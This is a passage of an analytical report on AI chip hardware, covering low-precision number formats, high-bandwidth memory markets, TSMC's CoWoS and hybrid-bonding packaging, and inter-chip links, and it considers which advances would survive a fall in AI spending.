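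Most of these failures depended more on the length of training than on frontier-scale compute. By the six-operations rule, the 8-billion-parameter model of Agrusa and colleagues failed at 1.4 × 10²² FLOP and Apertus at about 4 × 10²³. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1 percent of 10²⁶ FLOP and could catch most problems of this kind. Studying some failures takes even less compute. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* describes experiments on nearly a thousand models, each trained with at most 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

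Model size can also affect whether training succeeds. In *μnit Scaling* (2025), a 13-billion-parameter model failed to train properly in FP8 with the standard method. Size may also have caused Ultra's second breakdown, since the smaller Super completed 25 trillion tokens. A new format therefore needs some long runs with medium-sized models, but probably not a separate frontier-scale test. The first frontier model to use the format can serve as the final test, because developers save copies of the model during training and can return to a format with more bits if the loss rises.

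If a GPU sustains 500 TFLOP/s and rents for $2.50 an hour, Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run would take 400,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1 million. Adding the FP8 run for comparison would roughly double both figures. Many companies and public research projects could afford such a test even if AI spending fell substantially.

### Gains in practice

Training has gained much less from short formats than the peak speeds suggest. Hopper's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak, but *μnit Scaling* found FP8 training only 25 to 33 percent faster. For FP4, Nvidia rates the GB200's matrix units at four times their BF16 speed and the GB300's at six times. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a language model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, reports a gain of about 20 percent over BF16. A fourfold speedup of 22 percent of the running time would produce the same gain. The layers left in BF16,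 attention calculations, communication between chips, and scaling and rounding take up much of the rest. Larger models spend more of their time on big matrix multiplications, so they should gain more.

Running a finished model in low precision is easier than training one, because it doesn't involve gradients. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares BF16 and NVFP4 versions of the same model. On 13 of the tests, the NVFP4 version scored about 0.15 points lower on average, with individual results ranging from 2.4 points worse to 1.9 points better. BF16 weights take up 3.6 times as much memory as NVFP4 weights, so a chatbot limited by memory bandwidth could reply up to 3.6 times as fast with NVFP4. Accuracy may be harder to preserve in models trained for longer, since Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a finished model does more damage the more data it was trained on.

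### Below four bits

When asked in Singapore what would follow NVFP4, Dally said that formats could go well below four bits and some coding methods use less than one bit per number on average. He would not discuss upcoming chips, but conceded that "some of the easy things have been mined" and that the next step would be harder than going from 32 bits to 16.

Number formats have little room left to shrink. Moving from FP32 to NVFP4 cut the bits per number from 32 to 4.5, a factor of seven. With the same scale factors, a 2-bit format would take 2.5 bits per number and a 1-bit format would take 1.5, cutting the size by only a further factor of 1.8 or 3. Larger blocks would reduce the overhead of the scale factors, but each outlier would make more numbers less accurate. Shrinking the multiplier would save even less, since an FP4 multiplier forms only four one-bit products, and the circuits that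 add up the results in 32 bits do not shrink with the inputs. Coding methods that average less than one bit per number would mainly save memory, because the chip would have to decode the numbers before using them.

Accuracy also limits the gains from these formats. *QuEST* trained stable models with 1-bit weights and activations but found 4 bits slightly more efficient than 3. Below 4 bits, a model needs so many extra parameters to reach the same loss that they cancel out the benefit of using fewer bits.

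Designers can still get more accuracy from the same number of bits. Dally described logarithmic numbers, which store only a sign and a fractional exponent. In his example, their worst rounding error was 9 percent, compared with 13 percent for floating point. Multiplying two of them only requires adding their exponents. Adding them is awkward, but a chip can sort the products into a few running totals and convert the totals once at the end. Dally said the format hasn't caught on because floating point is almost as good.

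Nvidia can also give FP4 a larger share of the chip, as it did in Blackwell Ultra, which runs FP4 about three times as fast as FP8. An FP4 multiplier needs about a quarter of the one-bit products of an FP8 (E4M3) multiplier, so the ratio may be able to rise closer to four. After that, making FP4 faster requires more silicon or fewer circuits for other formats. Software improvements may bring larger gains in training, where most of FP4's advertised speed is still unused.

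### Buyers outside AI

Few customers outside AI want 4-bit arithmetic. Dally noted that graphics needs 32-bit numbers and scientific computing needs 64-bit ones. FP4 has only 15 distinct values, too few to represent the position of a shape's corner on a screen or the air pressure in a weather model. Gamers and scientists get some use from low-precision matrix units, but neither group would have paid for the move from FP8 to FP4, which was design work almost entirely for AI.

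That work would remain usable if AI demand collapsed, because the circuits are already in Blackwell chips, MXFP4 is an open standard, and Nvidia has published its NVFP4 training method and the software to run it. Hardware for 2-bit or 1-bit numbers would lose its main source of funding, but the missed gain would be small, because even a successful 1-bit format would cut data traffic by only about another factor of three.

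## High-bandwidth memory

Shorter number formats reduce the data a chip has to fetch, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers that data faster. HBM now costs more than all the other components of an AI chip combined. SK hynix and AMD developed it for gaming cards, but those went back to cheaper memory, and AI companies now buy nearly all HBM.

### How a stack works

Computers keep their working data in DRAM chips. An HBM stack has several DRAM dies, usually 8 or 12, on top of a base die that manages the traffic. Through-silicon vias, which are tiny vertical wires through the dies, carry data down to the base die. From there it crosses to the processor through a sheet of silicon that lies under both. Wiring on silicon is much finer than wiring on a circuit board, so there is room for thousands of connections, and no single wire has to be very fast:

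bandwidth in bytes per second = data wires × bits per second on each wire ÷ 8

Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card uses ordinary graphics memory, called GDDR7. Its 512 data wires run to 16 separate memory chips and carry 28 billion bits per second each, for a total of 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s). A single HBM4 stack reaches 2 TB/s with wires less than a third as fast.

| Generation | Data wires | Billion bits per second on each wire | TB/s per stack |
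|---|---|---|---|
| HBM (2015) | 1,024 | 1 | 0.13 |
| HBM3 (2022) | 1,024 | 6.4 | 0.82 |
| HBM3E (2024) | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1.23 |
| HBM4 (2026) | 2,048 | 8 | 2.05 |

*HBM3E vs HBM4* (Sean, 2026) gives the figures for the last three generations. Faster wires increased bandwidth eightfold and the wider interface doubled it, which together make up the 16-fold gain. Smaller memory cells contributed little, since they mainly increase capacity. Extra layers add capacity but not bandwidth, because all the layers share the same interface.

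### How memory limits a chatbot

Suppose a language model has 70 billion one-byte weights and runs on Nvidia's B300, whose eight HBM3E stacks hold 288 gigabytes (GB) and deliver 8 TB/s. For each token, the chip has to read the weights and the KV cache, which holds the intermediate results saved for earlier tokens. If each of the model's 80 layers saves 2,048 one-byte numbers per token, a 30,000-token conversation has a cache of about 5 GB.

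| | One conversation | 40 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to read | 70 GB | 70 GB |
| KV caches to read | 5 GB | 200 GB |
| Time to read everything once | 9.4 milliseconds | 34 milliseconds |
| Most tokens per second, each conversation | 107 | 30 |
| Most tokens per second, whole chip | 107 | 1,185 |

The server can read the weights once for all 40 conversations, but each conversation has its own cache. The arithmetic for all 40 takes less than 2 milliseconds, so the circuits that do it are idle about 95 percent of the time. More conversations would keep those circuits busier, but the memory has room for only 43. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double this server's output, while doubling the processor's peak speed would barely help.

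### From gaming cards to AI

AMD began the HBM project in 2007 because it wanted a larger share of the gaming market, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* (2025). Hynix, now SK hynix, joined in 2010, just after recovering from years under its creditors' control. The two companies helped make HBM an industry standard in 2013, while Micron backed a rival design that never became one. The first product to use HBM, AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, came out in June 2015 but made little impression on the market because HBM was so expensive. AMD used HBM in a few more gaming cards, the last in 2019, then returned to GDDR.

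Data-centre customers were more willing to pay. Nvidia's P100 used Samsung's HBM2 in 2016. Nvidia has used HBM in its data-centre GPUs ever since, while its desktop cards still rely on GDDR, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Intel's reconfigurable chips and Google's second TPU followed in 2017. Some router chips use HBM to hold data packets waiting for transmission. Supercomputers use it too, but they are a small market. Japan's Fugaku, the world's fastest in 2020, has about 159,000 processors with 32 GB of HBM each, which in total would equip only about 18,000 Nvidia B300 GPUs.

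SK hynix had trouble getting its HBM2 through customers' quality tests, and Korea JoongAng Daily describes its HBM team as an undesirable place to work at the time. SK hynix's position improved in 2022, when Nvidia used its HBM3 in the H100.

### Did Samsung give up on HBM in 2019?

Samsung disbanded its HBM team in 2019 because it thought the market would not grow much, according to the Korea Economic Daily article *Samsung establishes HBM team to up AI chip production yields* (Hwang, 2024). If this is right, it is a fairly direct example of what a memory maker does when it doesn't expect many AI customers.

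Hwang's claim is unsourced but plausible. Korea JoongAng Daily also describes growing doubts inside Samsung, where people saw HBM as complicated to develop and low in demand. Revenue across the memory industry fell by 32.6 percent in 2019, according to industry statistics in Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*, so Samsung had other reasons to cut costs.

Samsung's decision to disband its HBM team in 2019 does not necessarily mean it was abandoning HBM. It still had 40 percent of the HBM market in 2024. AJP's *Samsung Electronics moves HBM team back under DRAM division after one year* (2025) reports that Samsung dissolved another HBM team in November 2025, with AI demand booming, and moved the engineers into its DRAM design group. The 2019 decision may have been partly a similar reorganization.

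Samsung did lose its lead, though. In May 2024 it replaced the head of its chip business to try to catch up with SK hynix (Fortune, 2024). Reduced effort in 2019 is only one possible cause of Samsung's decline. TrendForce's *Rumors Hint at Samsung Losing HBM Edge Due to Talent Shift* (2024) covers another, the rumored move of Samsung engineers to SK hynix, which SK hynix denied.

SK hynix responded to the same weak market in the opposite way. It set up a task force from several departments for the next generation, HBM2E, and adopted a new way of filling the gaps between dies that removed heat better. Weak demand didn't stop HBM development, but it made progress depend heavily on SK hynix continuing to invest. If the company had also lost interest, the H100 would probably have had slower memory or arrived later.

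### HBM4 and its successors

The standards body JEDEC published HBM4 in April 2025, and by late 2026 it was replacing HBM3E. Sean reports that in October 2026 Samsung put HBM4 at about 60 percent of its HBM sales, while SK hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in the fourth quarter. HBM3E still made up most of Micron's shipments in its 2026 financial year.

Suppliers are sending out samples of the next version, HBM4E. SK hynix shipped 12-layer samples in June (Chen 2026, *SK Hynix ships HBM4E samples to customers*). Borecraft's blog post *The HBM4E sampling race obscures who actually holds Rubin* lists them at 4 TB/s per stack, 38 percent faster than HBM4, and Samsung's at 3.6 TB/s. The 38 percent figure implies about 2.9 TB/s for the HBM4 now on sale, well above the standard's 2 TB/s. Borecraft expects HBM4E to reach volume production only in late 2027, with Nvidia's Rubin Ultra.

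Memory makers used to produce the base die with the same process as the DRAM above it, but that process is poorly suited to fast logic circuits. For HBM4, SK hynix buys base dies from TSMC, and Samsung makes them on its own 4 nm process. This lets a customer move some circuits, such as the memory controller, from its processor to the base die, which frees space on the processor for arithmetic. Samsung was inviting customers to develop custom HBM4 with it in 2024, as Hwang reported.

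The HBM4 standard allows 16 layers and up to 64 GB per stack, and Micron has shown a 16-layer stack with 48 GB. But adding layers traps more heat and creates more chances of a defect. If each layer had a 99 percent chance of bonding correctly, 92 percent of 8-layer stacks would work but only 85 percent of 16-layer stacks.

In August 2026, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix for more 8-layer HBM4 because of heat, packaging yields and tight supply (Wang (2026), *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). By October, the two suppliers aimed to start volume shipments of 8-layer stacks to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, and Nvidia was reconsidering the memory for Rubin Ultra (Wang (2026), *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*).

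An 8-layer stack has the same bandwidth as a 12-layer stack but a third less capacity, and a given supply of DRAM dies makes 50 percent more 8-layer stacks than 12-layer ones. But with 8-layer stacks, the chip in the chatbot example would have room for 24 conversations instead of 43.

### Suppliers, customers and spending

SK hynix earned 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to estimates collected by Silicon Almanac. Micron's share was 5 percent in 2024. Nvidia is the largest buyer and Google's purchases are growing fastest, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026).

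These customers still want more than the suppliers can make. Volume shipments of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems may slip to the first half of 2027. People in the industry blame both HBM supply and problems with circuit-board materials, Lee (2026) reports in the Korean outlet Newspim. SK hynix is discussing orders for more HBM4 packaging and testing equipment, which would run from the first half of 2027, according to Kwon (2026) in the Korean newspaper ETNews. In 2024 the company was already planning a $14.6 billion complex in South Korea and a $4 billion packaging plant in Indiana, Fortune reported.

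Memory makers have good reason to expand. SK hynix had an operating margin of 80 percent in the third quarter of 2026. In December 2025 Micron expected the HBM market to grow from about $35 billion that year to about $100 billion in 2028. A year earlier, it had forecast $64 billion for 2028.

Customers now carry some of the risk by paying in advance. Micron's long-term contract liabilities, mainly money received for goods not yet delivered, rose from $142 million in August 2025 to $12.9 billion in September 2026. Such prepayments could keep development going for a while if new orders fell.

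### Memory's share of the cost of a chip

In *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on components for their AI chips. It multiplied the cost of each chip's parts by the number of chips produced each quarter.

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
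| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Varying memory's cost across its likely range, with the other costs held at their central values, gives it a share of 48 to 56 percent at the start and 60 to 67 percent at the end. These ranges overlap only if every other cost is also wrong, in the opposite direction. Memory's share therefore probably rose, though the size of the rise is less certain.

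Spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. One cause, Epoch AI notes, is that each chip carries more memory. The B300 has 288 GB, compared with 141 GB on the H200.

These figures imply that the four companies spent a little over $30 billion on HBM in 2025, out of a total market that Micron puts at $35 billion. Some of the remainder went to other makers of AI chips, so buyers outside AI probably accounted for less than a tenth of the market.

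### HBM's share of all DRAM

HBM takes up much more of the DRAM industry's factory space than its output suggests. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates these shares for the three large suppliers:

| End of year | Share of DRAM wafers | Share of DRAM bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% |

In 2026, a wafer of HBM yields about a third as many bits as a wafer of other DRAM. The vias and wide interface take up space on each die, and manufacturers lose more dies to defects during stacking.

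HBM's share of DRAM revenue has probably fallen during the boom. HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much as DDR5, the standard server memory. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports that TrendForce expected this ratio to narrow to one to two times by the end of 2026. If DDR5 prices are representative of all other DRAM, HBM's share of revenue would drop from 26–30 percent to 9–17 percent. This is a rough estimate, but TrendForce also reports that the share eased in 2026.

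Ordinary memory became so expensive that HBM has been less profitable than server DDR5 since the first quarter of 2026. Suppliers can move wafers between the two, so HBM buyers have to pay enough to match what suppliers could earn by using those wafers for DDR5. TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise several-fold in 2027.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The market researcher IDC (2025) attributed the memory shortage at the end of 2025 to manufacturers moving production from phone and PC memory to HBM and server DDR5 instead of expanding both. In June 2026, US trade associations for telecoms companies, carmakers, medical device makers and retailers asked the government to act, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

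*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Gangwar, 2026) gives IDC's December forecast for phones and PCs. Some of the figures below are calculated from the forecast's percentage changes.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

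The cheapest phones are affected most because memory makes up more of their cost. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Losing cheap models raises the average price even if no phone gets more expensive, so a 50 percent rise in the average over two years overstates how much the price of a given phone rises.

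HBM causes only part of this shortage. IDC finds that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available DRAM and flash storage capacity, while HBM uses less than a quarter of DRAM wafers. Much of the rest of that half is standard memory and storage for AI data centres. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that IDC's analysts do not expect PC sales to rebound even if AI demand cools.

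### What ordinary DRAM buyers would still fund

If AI demand collapsed, phones, PCs and ordinary servers would still need denser and more efficient DRAM. HBM would benefit because it uses the same manufacturing processes. Samsung can use its newest process for HBM4 through HBM5, but HBM5E needs the next one, D1d, according to Neowin's *Samsung reportedly postpones production for latest 10nm DRAM for indefinite period*. Samsung reportedly postponed D1d because too few chips worked and no customers were waiting. Ordinary buyers would probably pay for such a process eventually, but the timing would depend on their own needs.

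Most memory buyers outside AI would not pay for the features that make HBM fast. A phone does not need a 2,048-wire interface, a stack of 12 dies or a base die designed for another company's accelerator. Supercomputers and routers use HBM, but HBM orders for them might total no more than a few billion dollars a year.

A market of that size could support some progress. Bandwidth per stack grew about 30 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, even though the whole HBM market was still only about $4 billion in 2023, by Micron's estimate. AI spending has since greatly increased the number of stacks sold, but bandwidth per stack has grown only slightly faster, at about 37 percent a year if the HBM4 now on sale reaches 2.9 TB/s. The earlier rate is still too optimistic for a future without AI, because Nvidia and Google were already buying HBM for neural networks by 2017 and each new generation is harder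 to build.

HBM4 would remain available after a collapse, and HBM4E probably would too, since suppliers already have working samples. Customized base dies and 16-layer stacks would be the easiest projects to cancel. HBM5 might arrive years late, from one supplier instead of three.

If memory makers moved all HBM wafers to ordinary DRAM, they would increase the supply of ordinary DRAM by about 28 percent without building new plants. This would help phone and PC buyers but lower the prices that fund memory development. Chip designers could use GDDR instead of HBM, and gamers' purchases would continue to fund it, but the RTX 5090's 16 GDDR7 chips supply less than a quarter of the B300's bandwidth.

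## Advanced packaging, from CoWoS to hybrid bonding

An interposer is the sheet of silicon that connects HBM to a processor. It is one form of advanced packaging, which joins several dies in one unit with dense wiring. Advanced packaging also lets designers exceed the reticle limit and combine dies from different process nodes. Buyers of phones, cameras and desktop processors paid for much of this technology before AI companies did, but the largest packages are made only for AI.

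### Shorter wires and mixed processes

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), TSMC's former head of research explains why the company took up advanced packaging in 2009. The spacing of wires on circuit boards had barely shrunk in 20 years and was still about 110 microns, while TSMC could easily make wires a thousand times finer on silicon. Because of the wide wires, Nvidia had to place its memory chips far from the GPU. A simulation showed that driving signals over that distance carried a penalty of about 30 percent in speed and 60 percent in power. Mounting the GPU and memory side by side on an interposer would be worth almost two process nodes.

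Packaging also saves money on circuits that gain little from a new node. Chiang gives the example of analog circuits, which are cheaper to make on an older process. The trade association SEMI describes an early Intel design that stacked a 10 nm computing die on a 22 nm base die.

### Why two small dies can beat a large one

Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. A simple formula gives the share of dies without defects:

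yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

The table assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a wafer price of $17,000, Epoch AI's estimate for the process Nvidia uses for Blackwell. It excludes the cost of joining the dies.

| Design | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working chips per wafer | Silicon cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 800 mm² die | 64 | 45% | 29 | $590 |
| Two 400 mm² dies | 143 | 67% | 48 | $355 |
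| Two 800 mm² dies | 64 | 45% | 14 | $1,180 |

The first two designs contain the same amount of silicon, but the one with smaller dies costs 40 percent less. Most of the saving comes from testing the dies before joining them. If a manufacturer joined untested dies in pairs, both dies would work in only 45 percent of pairs (0.67 × 0.67), which is no better than the large die's yield. The formula overstates the saving somewhat, because chipmakers can often switch off a faulty part of a large die and sell the rest.

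### AMD's desktop and server processors

AMD used small dies, or chiplets, to compete with Intel in ordinary processors. Its first EPYC server processor, in 2017, had four dies of 213 square millimetres with eight cores each. AMD estimated that a single die with all 32 cores would have measured 777 square millimetres. The four dies used about 10 percent more silicon, partly for the links between them, but cost 41 percent less. The formula above gives a saving of 38 percent.

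AMD sold the same die on its own in desktop processors, so one design served both the server and desktop markets. In 2019, again without depending on AI customers, it moved the memory and input-output circuits to a separate die. The cores used a new 7 nm process, while the other circuits stayed on 12 nm in desktop processors and 14 nm in server ones. AMD joined these dies through an ordinary package base without a silicon interposer, which kept the cost low enough for desktop PCs.

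### Nvidia's second die

Blackwell's two dies measure about 800 square millimetres each, so they double the silicon in each GPU. In the *NUS120* talk, Dally admitted that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" with this factor of two. As the table shows, two full-size dies cost twice as much as one, so this doubling leaves the silicon cost per unit of performance unchanged. The fivefold performance gain from the H100 to the B200 is only 2.5-fold per square millimetre of silicon.

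A second die could still improve performance per dollar if the rest of the package stayed the same. Processor dies make up only about 13 percent of the component cost of AI chips, so adding a die without adding memory would double the peak speed and raise component cost by perhaps 7 percent, plus the cost of a larger interposer. But programs limited by memory speed would gain almost nothing. Nvidia also roughly doubled the memory between the H200 and the B300, so component cost rose roughly in step with performance.

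The remaining benefit is faster communication. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia had already put two GPUs on one board in products such as the K80, but connected them through a relatively slow switch. Blackwell's dies have a much faster direct link, so software can treat them as one GPU. The faster link saves some time and networking equipment when a model is too big for one die, but it probably improves performance per dollar by much less than a factor of two.

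Larger packages also put more components at risk, because the manufacturer loses the dies and memory inside any package that fails its final test. Epoch AI's cost model of the B200 assumed a packaging yield of 65 to 95 percent. Yields now seem to be higher. TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports yields above 98 percent on several AI products with even larger packages.

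### CoWoS before AI

TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. TSMC attaches finished dies to a wafer of interposers, then mounts each assembly on a substrate, the base that connects it to the circuit board. Chiang Shang-yi, TSMC's head of research and development, asked for 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment to develop it, and the company's founder, Morris Chang, agreed at once. A manufacturing process three generations old worked well for the interposers.

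Chiang had designed CoWoS for GPUs and memory, but Nvidia turned it down. Its purchasing executive complained that TSMC wanted a 30 percent margin while packaging companies accepted 5 percent, and that those companies were more willing to hold inventory for Nvidia. Chiang later realized that an untried technology was also a serious risk for any customer.

The first buyer was the FPGA maker Xilinx. According to EEJournal (2010), Xilinx had spent five years on its own research into joining dies, so it must have started several years before TSMC. Xilinx began shipping the Virtex-7 2000T in October 2011. The chip had four dies on an interposer with more than 10,000 connections (Semiconductor Digest, *Xilinx FPGA boasts 6.8B transistors*, 2011). Xilinx (2011) advertised it as twice the size of competing devices.

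Xilinx ordered just 50 wafers a month, and Chiang recalls becoming a joke inside TSMC. He was disappointed that Xilinx only wanted to make a very big chip that it could sell early, at a high price, as its next generation. Blackwell's second die serves much the same purpose.

Chiang has also named Huawei as the first customer, in an interview reported in TrendForce's *Chiang Shang-yi, Former TSMC Co-COO, Shares China Experience and CoWoS Development* (2023). Xilinx's dated announcements are stronger evidence than either recollection. By October 2013, TSMC was producing all of Xilinx's 28 nm multi-die chips in volume, for customers in telecommunications, supercomputing, medical imaging and chip prototyping (TSMC, 2013).

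Phones were a much bigger market, but CoWoS was too expensive for them. A Qualcomm executive told Chiang that the company would pay one cent per square millimetre, but TSMC calculated that CoWoS cost seven. For a phone chip of 100 square millimetres, that is $7 instead of $1. TSMC therefore developed InFO, a cheaper method with lower performance, which helped it win Apple's phone processor orders from Samsung.

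Nvidia adopted CoWoS for the P100 in 2016, seven years after Chiang proposed it. A data-centre GPU that sold for thousands of dollars could absorb the cost of an interposer.

### The expansion since 2023

Demand for AI chips outgrew TSMC's packaging capacity in 2023, and TSMC has been expanding that capacity since. Estimates for the end of 2026 range from about 130,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month, at least 2,600 times Xilinx's first orders. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives the lower figure and reports a plan to reach 260,000 by 2028. The higher figure is from the Japanese bank Mizuho, which raised its forecast from 120,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 in 2027.

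TSMC's financial statements give firmer figures for the company as a whole. The packaging revenue below is calculated from packaging's share of the total.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue | $90 billion | $122 billion | about $176 billion |
| Packaging's share | about 8% | slightly over 10% | low teens |
| Packaging revenue | about $7 billion | over $12 billion | about $19–23 billion |
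| All capital spending | $29.8 billion | $40.9 billion | $60–64 billion |

The 2025 totals come from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Packaging's share for 2024 comes from TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*, and its share for later years comes from StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the same earnings call. The 2026 revenue estimate uses the 44 percent growth TSMC forecast in October.

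TSMC plans to spend 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and other items, compared with the $100 million that Chiang requested. Even so, chief executive C.C. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the shortage of packaging was limiting his customers' growth.

Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia has 63 to 70 percent of CoWoS capacity, measured in wafers. Nvidia's share of revenue could be higher because its packages are unusually complex. Amazon is among the other customers that want more capacity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that Amazon's chip division has recently increased the number of AI designs it sends to TSMC.

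Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity may now fall. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to gain share in 2027 because AI agents need more general-purpose processors. These processors have many other uses, but the extra demand comes from AI data centres, so it would not protect TSMC from a fall in AI spending.

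### Larger packages, panels and Intel

TSMC has been making packages with interposers 3.5 times the reticle limit since 2024, according to its CoWoS page. It now mass-produces packages about 5.5 times the limit. TSMC is also developing versions 9 and 14 times the limit, 张 reports in *台积电法说会*, citing the company's October 2026 earnings call.

Round wafers waste a lot of space when packages are this large. A square package of 14 times the reticle limit would measure about 110 millimetres on each side. Only three would fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, leaving about half of it unused. TSMC is developing CoPoS, which replaces the wafer with a rectangular panel, and expects it to help control costs. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* that the company is speeding up this work while it expands CoWoS.

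Intel's EMIB method replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate only where two dies meet, so the fine wiring takes up much less silicon. The newest version, EMIB-T, also carries power and signals vertically through the bridges. Wei welcomed it as a competitor on the July call, because customers who package their chips elsewhere can still buy more wafers from TSMC. CoWoS-L, which Nvidia uses for Blackwell, also relies on small bridges, but embeds them in an interposer made mostly of cheaper material.

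Enlarging the package from 5.5 to 14 times the reticle limit would let it hold about 2.5 times as much silicon and memory, but buyers would have to pay for nearly all of it.

### Hybrid bonding

Most advanced packages connect dies with tiny solder bumps, but hybrid bonding joins their copper pads directly. The manufacturer polishes two surfaces extremely flat and presses them together so that their insulating material sticks. Heat then makes the copper pads expand and fuse. Solder bumps are often about 40 microns apart, while the copper pads in AMD's first stacked processors were 9 microns apart. This spacing fits about 20 times as many connections in the same area.

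Camera makers were the first large customers for hybrid bonding. Sony began mass-producing hybrid-bonded image sensors for phones in 2016. These sensors put the light-sensitive pixels on one die and the processing circuits on another behind it, so the circuits take no space away from the pixels.

AMD brought hybrid bonding to processors in 2022. It bonded a die with 64 MB of cache, a small and very fast memory, on top of a desktop processor that already had 32 MB. AMD advertised a 15 percent average speedup in games. It also sold server versions for engineering simulations, which often reuse the same data.

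AI chips adopted hybrid bonding later. AMD's MI300X, released in late 2023, bonds eight computing dies to four base dies and places them beside eight stacks of HBM on an interposer. A closely related version powers El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2026, TSMC named this kind of stacking as a focus of its packaging investment, according to StatementDog's summary. Memory makers may also need hybrid bonding for taller HBM stacks.

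### What buyers outside AI would keep

If AI demand collapsed, the use of chiplets would change little, because they make ordinary desktop and server processors cheaper. Hybrid bonding would still be used in cameras and cache, although those customers might not pay for stacks as large and hot as an AI accelerator. Phones would still sustain demand for InFO and its successors. Phones accounted for 22 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or almost $9 billion.

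Without AI demand, CoWoS would continue on a much smaller scale. FPGAs, network chips and supercomputers can justify an interposer, but Xilinx's early orders show how small such markets can be. If buyers outside AI took 5 percent of the capacity expected at the end of 2026, they would need about 6,500 wafers a month, which TSMC could supply for years without new equipment. TSMC would have little reason to finish the packages of 9 and 14 times the reticle limit, or the panels meant to make them affordable.

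TSMC could also stop expanding fairly quickly. According to Chen, packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, while a new chip factory takes two to three years to build. Stopping would hurt peak performance per package more than performance per dollar, since a buyer could use two smaller packages instead of one large one and accept slower communication between them. If TSMC cut prices to fill idle CoWoS lines, makers of ordinary processors might be able to afford interposers that AI companies now outbid them for.

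## Links between chips, from NVLink to co-packaged optics

Even the largest package holds too little memory for the biggest models. In 2023 Dally estimated that one copy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, needed 20 GPUs. Chips that share a model must exchange results constantly, so the links between them limit how much of the chips' peak performance a program can use. US government laboratories were early customers for fast GPU links. AI companies now buy most of them, and their demand is also bringing optical links into the switch package.

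### One layer on eight chips

In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, Dally described three ways to divide the work of training. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs has a full copy of the model, trains it on different data and exchanges weight updates after every batch. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, which pass their results along. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across GPUs, and it needs the fastest links because the GPUs have to combine their results within every layer.

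Suppose eight of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs process 1,000 tokens using two consecutive matrices split among them. For each token, the matrices turn 16,384 numbers into 65,536 and back again. Each GPU does an eighth of the arithmetic and ends up with a partial sum for every output, which takes 33 megabytes per GPU at two bytes per number. To add up the partial sums and distribute the totals, each GPU sends seven-eighths of that amount twice, or 57 megabytes. According to Nvidia, a Rubin GPU has 3 TB/s of bandwidth to other GPUs in its rack and 0.45 TB/s to other racks. Both figures count traffic in both directions, so the GPU can send at half those rates.

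| | 16-bit arithmetic | 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the arithmetic | 134 microseconds | 15 microseconds |
| Time for the exchange, within the rack | 38 microseconds | 38 microseconds |
| Time for the exchange, between racks | 255 microseconds | 255 microseconds |
| Share of time spent on arithmetic, within the rack | 78% | 29% |
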